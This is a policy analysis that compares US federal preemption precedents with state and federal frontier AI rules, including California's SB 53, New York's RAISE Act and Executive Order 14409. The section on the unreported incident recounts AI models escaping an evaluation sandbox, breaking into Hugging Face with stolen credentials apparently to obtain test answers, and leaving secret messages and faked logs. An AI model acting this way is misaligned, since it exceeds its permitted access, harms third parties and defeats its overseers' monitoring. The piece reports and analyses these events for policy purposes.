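Congress sometimes passes no law at all. The Carnegie Endowment called digital privacy the nearest precedent for the AI debate, because states have regulated it while disagreement over preemption has blocked federal bills. Congress also failed to pass a national framework for driverless cars in 2017. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that getting the cars onto roads sooner would have saved many lives. This argument supports preemption only if a federal law would have sped up their introduction.

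### A federal minimum for medical records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the federal health department to write privacy rules if Congress did not pass its own within three years. Congress missed the deadline, so the department wrote the rules, and most hospitals and insurers had to follow them from 2003. The rules override contrary state laws unless those laws protect patients' privacy more strictly.

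A hospital can usually comply with both federal and state privacy law by following the stricter rule. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows up to 60 days to tell patients about a data breach, while California gives its hospitals 15 business days. California also lets patients sue over leaked records, which HIPAA does not. States can also protect data that HIPAA doesn't cover. It does not apply to most health apps, so Washington State passed a law in 2023 that covers the health data they collect.

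This flexibility means a company working in many states needs lawyers to compare all their laws. Most hospitals work in one state or a few, whereas frontier AI developers sell everywhere. A federal floor would still work for AI rules that a developer can satisfy once for the whole country, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. It would work less well for rules on training.

### California's permission to go further

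California limited car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers first argued that California was a special case, but asked for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965. In 1967 it overrode state standards but allowed California to apply for a waiver.

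The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless California fails to meet one of three conditions. The California Air Resources Board's *California & the Waiver* (2019) lists them: the state's standards must be at least as protective as the federal ones, address "compelling and extraordinary conditions," and give manufacturers a feasible timetable. Other states that have had poor air quality may adopt California's standards but may not write their own. By 2019, thirteen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards.

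California has used this power often, receiving more than 100 waivers by 2024, according to *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*, a Congressional Research Service report. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2007) described the state as a laboratory for technologies, such as the catalytic converter, that the whole country later adopted. Other governments can evidently learn from a state's rule on a nationally sold product, at least about whether a technology works.

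The weakness of this arrangement is that the federal government can withdraw its permission. The EPA granted a waiver in 2013 for California's greenhouse gas standards and its electric vehicle sales requirement, withdrew it in 2019, and restored it in 2022, according to the EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards; Advanced Clean Car Program*. In 2025 Congress rescinded the state's authority to end sales of new gas-powered cars after 2035. California sued over that decision, and the case is still pending.

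In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, one of them from 2009, for repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal regulations by a simple majority. *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) reported that repeal would leave carmakers without any federal or state tailpipe standards for greenhouse gases. California replied that waivers are not regulations. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA's move and accused the agency of "gamesmanship" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn the ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeal, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026).

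A similar waiver for AI would limit developers to two standards while letting one state try something stricter. Giving that privilege to California would be harder to justify, though, because a dangerous AI model threatens Californians no more than Texans, whereas Los Angeles had unusually bad smog. Developers would also need some protection from each new president granting or revoking the waiver.

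### State inspectors for radioactive materials

Hospitals, laboratories and factories use radioactive materials for work such as treating cancer and checking welds. Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has let a governor sign an agreement under which the state licenses and inspects these users in place of the federal government. The state's program must protect public health adequately and be compatible with federal standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews each program periodically and can take authority back from the state.

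About forty states have signed agreements, and they oversee more than four-fifths of the licenses. Participation is voluntary, so the arrangement does not violate the anticommandeering rule. States can also leave, as Idaho did in 1991 when it returned its program to the federal government.

The federal government alone regulates the safety of nuclear reactors, but states still have some power over them. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors because the state's reasons were economic. A year later it allowed the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, to seek punitive damages under state law. Congress could likewise take over AI safety standards without abolishing injury claims.

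Agreements of this kind would suit regulating the use of AI better than regulating its development. State inspectors could visit thousands of hospitals and employers that use AI, many of which they already know. There are too few frontier developers to keep forty state inspectorates busy.

### Federal approval and the right to sue

The federal government approves both medical devices and drugs, but injured patients have very different rights to sue depending on which one harmed them. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after a balloon catheter burst during his heart procedure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected his claims because the FDA had approved the device, and a 1976 statute bars state requirements that differ from federal ones. A jury verdict that the design was unsafe would have been such a requirement. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

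This protection covers only devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding review, which took about 1,200 hours on average. Most devices go through a quicker review, which compares them with products already on sale and took about 20 hours on average. In an earlier case, the Court let patients sue over a device cleared that way.

Drugs have no similar preemption clause. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld her award because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval.

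Blocking lawsuits gives companies certainty, but it also removes a check on the regulator's mistakes. After *Riegel*, a federal judge dismissed lawsuits from patients who had a model of heart wire that Medtronic had withdrawn because it could fracture. Medtronic later paid to settle many of the claims, although the ruling left patients with little bargaining power.

Congress could offer AI developers similar protection in return for a federal review, but the review would have to cover the same harms as the protection. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't show how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. Models also change more often than catheters do, so an approval could quickly go out of date. The drug arrangement suits AI better while federal testing remains narrow, because it leaves companies responsible for dangers they discover after release.

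### Spam and a weaker national rule

In 2003 California passed a law that would have banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. Before the law took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such email until the recipient opts out. Ordinary recipients cannot sue under the act, and it overrides state laws aimed at commercial email, except to the extent that they ban falsehood or deception.

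Legitimate businesses gained one clear rule, but spam still made up most of the world's email for years. California's law might not have done much better, since many spammers were abroad or already breaking the law, and better filters did more for users than either legislature. Congress preempted the state law before it took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. Federal preemption of a new state AI law could likewise prevent anyone from learning whether that law works.

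### National banks and predatory mortgages

The strongest warning about preemption comes from the mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis. Congress had passed a law against abusive home loans in 1994, but its price thresholds were so high that it covered almost no mortgages. North Carolina passed a stronger law in 1999. By the end of 2007, thirty states and the District of Columbia had some kind of law on subprime mortgages, according to White, Reid and colleagues in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*. The stricter laws restricted terms such as early repayment penalties, or required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans.

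Federal regulators exempted the lenders they supervised. The Office of Thrift Supervision did so for federal savings institutions in 1996. In August 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ruled that Georgia's law did not apply to one bank and its subsidiaries. A broader OCC rule in early 2004 exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. Much as AI companies do today, the OCC argued that differing state laws imposed heavy compliance costs, especially on smaller banks that worked in several states.

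Other mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, which gave researchers a comparison group. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, examined about 1.1 million risky mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. They measured the odds that a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind, after adjusting for factors such as credit scores and local house prices. For loans in states with strict laws, they then compared the change at national banks with the change at independent mortgage companies:

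Preemption effect = (national banks' odds after ÷ before) ÷ (independent companies' odds after ÷ before)

Both sets of odds are relative to national banks' loans in states without strict laws. A result above 1 means that the exempted banks' loans worsened more than the general market did.

The result for fixed-rate refinancing loans was 1.20, a 20 percent increase in the odds of default. Before the exemption, the odds of default on national banks' loans of this type were 35 percent lower in states with strict laws than in other states, but afterwards they were only 14 percent lower. The banks also made more of these loans with risky features. About 12 percent of the fixed-rate refinancing loans in the sample fell seriously behind, and from that level a 20 percent increase in the odds means about two more bad loans in every hundred.

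Ding and colleagues found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on loans to buy homes. They suggested that state laws had been weaker for home-purchase loans, so exemption from those laws changed less. But adjustable-rate loans to buy homes had the highest rate of serious delinquency, at 29 percent. Preemption therefore seems to have made one part of the market worse, but it did not cause the whole crisis.

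The study has other limits. It left out mortgages that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended before December 2006. It also assumed the two groups of lenders would otherwise have changed in the same way. A Columbia Law School program for state attorneys general funded the study, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), and attorneys general had an interest in the result.

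Other researchers have since found related effects with different methods. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) found that the exempted banks made more loans with early repayment penalties and more loans whose balance could grow over time. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) compared counties where national banks made many of the loans with counties where they made few. In states with strict laws, the exemption raised annual lending by 11 to 15 percent more in the counties with the most national bank lending. House prices and local employment also rose faster in those counties, then fell more sharply.

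Late payments in those counties fell by about 30 percent during the boom and rose by a similar amount in the recession. Easier credit helped households keep up with their payments at first but left them more fragile. A review of the policy in 2006 would have found more lending, more jobs and fewer late payments. If Congress preempted state AI laws for three years and then judged the results, it could likewise miss a risk that takes longer to appear.

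In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law. State consumer finance laws now generally apply to national banks unless they discriminate against those banks, or prevent or significantly interfere with the exercise of their federal powers. The OCC must decide case by case whether to override a state law and support its decisions with substantial evidence, and courts owe those decisions less deference. The act also ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries. Congress also created a federal consumer finance regulator and required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, while letting states protect borrowers further.

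Some lawyers think preemption in banking is still worthwhile despite its drawbacks. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) argues that the burden of making national banks obey fifty sets of state laws would far outweigh the benefits.

The new standard has not ended the dispute either. In May 2026 the OCC declared that federal law overrides a New York law requiring banks to pay interest on money homeowners set aside for taxes and insurance, along with 13 similar laws. The OCC says it followed the case-by-case rule (*Preemption Determination*, 2026), but critics accuse it of reviving the approach that Congress had curtailed (Sanneh, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*, 2026). Ten states sued in August (Finkelstein, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*, 2026). Appeals courts disagree about such laws, and the Supreme Court has asked for the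 administration's views (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

The mortgage case shows that preemption can be unsafe even when a federal rule exists. The 1994 federal law applied to almost none of the loans that states were trying to regulate. For AI, Congress would need to compare what its own rules require with what the preempted state laws had required, and decide whether an agency may widen the preemption later.

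### Airlines and the case for uniformity

Aviation is the best-known success for national rules. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. Flying became far safer over the following decades, though better engines, radar and training also helped. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash until January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

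In 1978 Congress stopped controlling airline fares and routes and barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services. Adjusted for inflation, fares have since fallen by well over a third. Most economists credit competition for much of the fall, although fares were already declining before 1978. The ban on state rules mattered because states could otherwise have brought back the controls Congress had removed.

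States provided some of the best evidence for airline deregulation. Federal fare controls did not cover airlines that flew only within one state, and Pacific Southwest Airlines charged about half as much in California as federally regulated airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere. Congress could therefore see that cheaper flights were possible before it deregulated fares nationwide.

Passengers lost some protection in return. They can sue an airline for breaking its own contract, but generally not under a state's consumer protection law. After travelers spent hours trapped on grounded planes in 2007, New York required airlines to provide food, water and working toilets during long delays. A federal appeals court struck down the law in March 2008 because it regulated airline service. A similar federal rule did not take effect until April 2010.

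In both frontier AI and aviation, a few companies sell expensive products nationwide. But planes must follow the same rules to avoid collisions, while AI models can usually operate safely under different state rules. Aviation also had an expert safety regulator with binding powers twenty years before Congress barred states from regulating fares and service. No federal agency yet has comparable statutory powers over frontier models, so preempting state laws now would make the rules uniform without the safety system that made uniformity acceptable in aviation.

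## The state layer: what state AI laws require

California passed the first state law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Many more state laws apply to the use of AI, such as in hiring or chatbots for children.

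### The three laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two kinds of AI developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum found much the same definitions in the New York and Illinois laws.

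All three laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. In California, this means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
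- escape the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations, the harm would probably fall outside this definition because it did not come from a single incident. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53 also does not cover disinformation, discrimination, environmental damage or governments' use of AI to score people. Other state laws deal with some of these problems.

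| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
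| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None comparable | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Department of Financial Services | None explicit |
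| Ownership filings with the state | Not required | Required | Required |

*New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026), gives the 2027 starting dates. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), gives the later date for the Illinois audits.

The different deadlines matter less than they appear to, because a company that has described an incident to New York within 72 hours has already done most of the work for California's report. New York's rulemaking power could matter more, since its Department of Financial Services can add detail without waiting for the legislature. According to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.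 SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

California's fines are small for large frontier developers. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Several violations could raise the total, but bad publicity would probably cost most of these companies more.

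### California's safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

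The major developers were already publishing frameworks, so SB 53 mainly adds a requirement that each company comply with its own framework and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about it. The attorney general can now enforce commitments that used to be voluntary.

The state does not decide how good a company's promise has to be. An analysis for the California State Assembly observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these documents. xAI could therefore comply with a cursory plan, although Bullock noted that its competitors' frameworks typically gave much more detail. The law even gives companies a reason to be vague, because the state can penalize a company that breaks its promise, and a promise only to consider suitable safeguards is harder to break than one to withhold any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

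SB 53 also allows companies to weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

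Supporters of the law accept these limits for the sake of flexibility. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains the strategy: the state lets companies design their own safety practices, collects evidence on how well those practices work, and uses it to write better policy later. This depends on the state receiving the evidence, and in the summer of 2026 California did not receive a report on the most serious incident then known.

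### The incident that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally prevent hacking. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

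At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
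3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

No deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses came to light, so the first three did not apply. It is less clear whether the fourth did. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. In late August, after the hearing, outside investigators reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could argue that this was deception meant to defeat monitoring, although it would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The emergency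 office has not adopted that reading. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those also fell outside the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of these incidents only because companies chose to reveal them. Reporting them to the state would not have made them public. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that the emergency office summarizes them anonymously once a year for the governor and legislature.

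Attorney General Rob Bonta took the most visible enforcement step in the law's first year when he announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but the attack changed its position. In August 2026, it asked California to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an expert suggested that the company might also benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. Both motives are plausible, but the gap in the reporting rule exists regardless of why OpenAI wants to close it.

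Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing it, because federal regulation would work better.

Governor Newsom has since moved closer to SB 1047. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that on September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which appeared in November. They call for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training and after release, and wider incident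 reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

These powers do not yet exist and may take time to arrive. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up or the state uses another special procedure (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028.

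### When companies choose and pay their auditors

Illinois already requires outside audits, which California is considering. But Bullock expects a race to the bottom because the developer pays the auditor.

Customers usually push sellers to do better work, but a company that has to buy an audit may prefer one that is quick, cheap and favorable. If one auditor is known for reporting every weakness it finds, a developer can hire a competitor instead. The strict auditor must then relax its standards or lose business, and after a few years most of the remaining auditors may be lenient.

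A small market makes the pressure worse. If the law covered only five developers, an auditor that offended one of them would risk losing a fifth of its possible clients.

Some incentives favor careful audits. An auditor has a reputation to protect, and a developer may want a credible audit to reassure customers or insurers. These incentives are strongest when outsiders can tell a careful audit from a careless one, which is difficult in a field with few settled standards. But Bullock thinks that only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after something goes wrong would ultimately discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything.

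The investigation of the OpenAI attack shows how much a company can control even when outsiders do the work. OpenAI voluntarily gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access covering only June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. They still published embarrassing findings, including that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. A limited investigation can be useful, but this one left out some of the questions a regulator would most want answered.

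Illinois could reduce the problem by having a state agency license auditors, assign them to companies or set the scope of each audit, but SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to do so. Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a technical auditing program for companies based in other states.

California has started to set up a system for credentialing AI auditors, which Illinois lacks even though it will require audits. SB 813, a 2026 law, creates a voluntary system in which the state credentials independent verification organizations, with the criteria due by May 1, 2027. A company that passes an audit by one of these organizations can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets standards for their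 independence. Moses notes that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

### Colorado's reversal on discrimination

Colorado tried to regulate AI's use more broadly than any of the three frontier laws regulate its development. Its 2024 act applied to "high-risk" systems, those that help make important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education or health care. According to Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ*, developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act also required risk management programs, impact assessments, disclosures, and ways for people to correct errors or appeal.

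If a landlord used software to screen tenants, the 2024 act would have required the software's developer to document the system and the landlord to assess, before anyone complained, whether it disadvantaged protected groups. A rejected applicant could have corrected mistaken data and appealed, in some cases to a person.

Businesses objected to the paperwork, the risk of lawsuits and the difficulty of following different rules in different states. Colorado Governor Jared Polis shared some of these concerns when he signed the act and asked for changes. Legislators delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, while a working group looked for a compromise. In April 2026, xAI sued, arguing that developers would have to adjust their systems' results by race and sex to avoid statistical disparities. The lawsuit led a court to pause enforcement.

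Colorado then replaced the act with SB 189, which Bullock described as less onerous and friendlier to business. The new law is narrower and relies more on transparency and disclosure, which makes it easier for companies to comply with but does less to prevent discrimination. A tenant whose landlord discloses that software played a part in a rejection learns where to direct a complaint, but not whether the software treats similar applicants differently, and few tenants could find that out themselves. Existing discrimination law still applies to the landlord.

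Other states have also become more cautious. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, legislators turned to narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks.

### Texas, training data and chatbots

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing AI for certain harmful purposes. For example, it bans developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It also bans developing a system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Built In, a technology industry site, ranks TRAIGA with SB 53 among the most notable state AI laws.

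TRAIGA requires proof of intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough. If hiring software rejected older applicants because of a flaw nobody had noticed, the employer would probably not violate the Texas act. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the employer and the developer to take reasonable care to find the flaw. The Texas approach costs honest companies much less, but it does little to prevent accidental harm, which is the main worry about software that learns from past decisions.

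Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post documentation about their training data. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. The law has no revenue threshold, so it reaches many companies that SB 53 does not. It may help authors find out whether a company used certain kinds of work, but it does not entitle them to payment or stop the company from using the work.

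Most chatbot laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond safely when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. New York has applied both requirements to AI companions since November 2025. California's SB 243 has imposed similar duties on companion chatbots since January 2026. For users known to be minors, it also requires reminders to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit images. It lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

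A private right to sue considerably changes how a law is enforced. An attorney general with limited staff will probably pursue only a few large operators, while private lawyers can bring cases against anyone when the likely recovery justifies the expense. This strengthens enforcement where the state lacks capacity, but it also increases the risk for small companies, which may have to settle weak claims because fighting them costs too much.

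### Which offices enforce the laws

Two state offices have most of the responsibility for carrying out California's SB 53. The attorney general can seek penalties in court. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and confidential risk summaries. It must review the incident reports and can pass them to other authorities, but it cannot order a company to shut down a model. The state Department of Technology can advise the legislature to change which companies the law covers.

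The emergency office has begun to hire specialists, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 while at Oxford. Specialists are still scarce overall. Moses cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, the state with the most AI companies.

An office that cannot inspect a company depends heavily on what employees tell it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This protection is useful because a dangerous experiment may be legal. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees who qualify. Employees who are unsure whether they qualify may not report what they know.

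New York gave its rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department could use that power to demand more detailed safety frameworks than xAI's. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as rigorously as a federal agency. The department's experience supervising complex firms may still give it an advantage over an office that starts with none.

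The Texas attorney general alone enforces TRAIGA and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. An attorney general's office can investigate a complaint about a chatbot or a misleading advertisement with the skills it uses in other consumer cases, but it is much less prepared to judge whether a new model could help someone attack a water system.

Many states are still studying AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to do so and that 18 had published reports. The reports emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, which they often discussed only superficially. The committees advise legislators and generally do not enforce anything, so they are only a first step toward a capable regulator.

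The duties states have imposed so far suit this limited capacity. A small office can check whether a company has published a framework, and a court can decide whether the company lied about it. California's November proposals would require much more. To order an emergency shutdown, the state would need people who could understand an unfamiliar model within hours, judge whether the danger justified cutting off its users, and defend the decision in court.

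## The federal layer: testing and release of frontier models

The federal government already uses some of the powers that California's November proposals would create. It tests frontier models before release, and in June 2026 it forced one off the market. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so officials rely on agreements with developers, presidential orders and export control law. Of these, only export control law lets them compel developers to act.

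| Measure | Legal basis | Does it bind developers? | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the Commerce Department's center | Agreements with developers | No | Each developer decides whether to take part | None needed |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | The president's general authority | No | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers | None in the order |
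| Restriction on Fable 5, June 12 | Export control law | Yes | Commerce Department | Mostly inside the department |
| Framework for testing before release | Executive Order 14409 | Officially no | Full rules unpublished | Unpublished |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 29 | The president's general authority | No, only federal agencies | The president | None needed |
| Industry accord, September 29, and its later deadlines | Voluntary agreement | No | Each company, after talks with a White House task force | None |

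### A small testing center

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, depends on developers' consent. It has no legal power to demand a model or block its release, though some bills in Congress would change that. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the new center. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

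The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

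The White House has been taking more control of the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the center might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, while others thought it might gain influence and money. Both could happen. If the center resumed publishing its results, outsiders could more easily notice whether political pressure had changed them.

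### The June order on testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how the system should work:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
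2. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers could.

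The access period requested in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period in the signed order delays companies less but gives evaluators less time to find capabilities that appear only after long use.

The order rests on the president's general authority and names no statute that would let him require testing. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director's decision can't sue under it, but can decline to take part.

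Coverage depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the Commerce Department's center could still test it if the developer agreed.

States have no part in the testing or the decisions, but the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities obtain cybersecurity tools, including access to covered models where appropriate. A state could benefit from this even without its own AI experts.

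### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. A company that sells a chatbot to the public doesn't normally know its users' citizenship, which probably explains why Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

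The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Violators face fines, and willful violators can go to prison. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down an arbitrary decision. Congress exempted export control decisions from that review. A company can generally appeal within the department. It can also ask a court to rule that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it can't challenge a decision there just for being unreasonable.

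A developer in Anthropic's position could argue that the department had exceeded its powers. In earlier guidance, the department told cloud companies that a customer who only runs software on their servers usually has not received an export. But a lawsuit could take months, and a frontier model may be out of date by the time a court decides.

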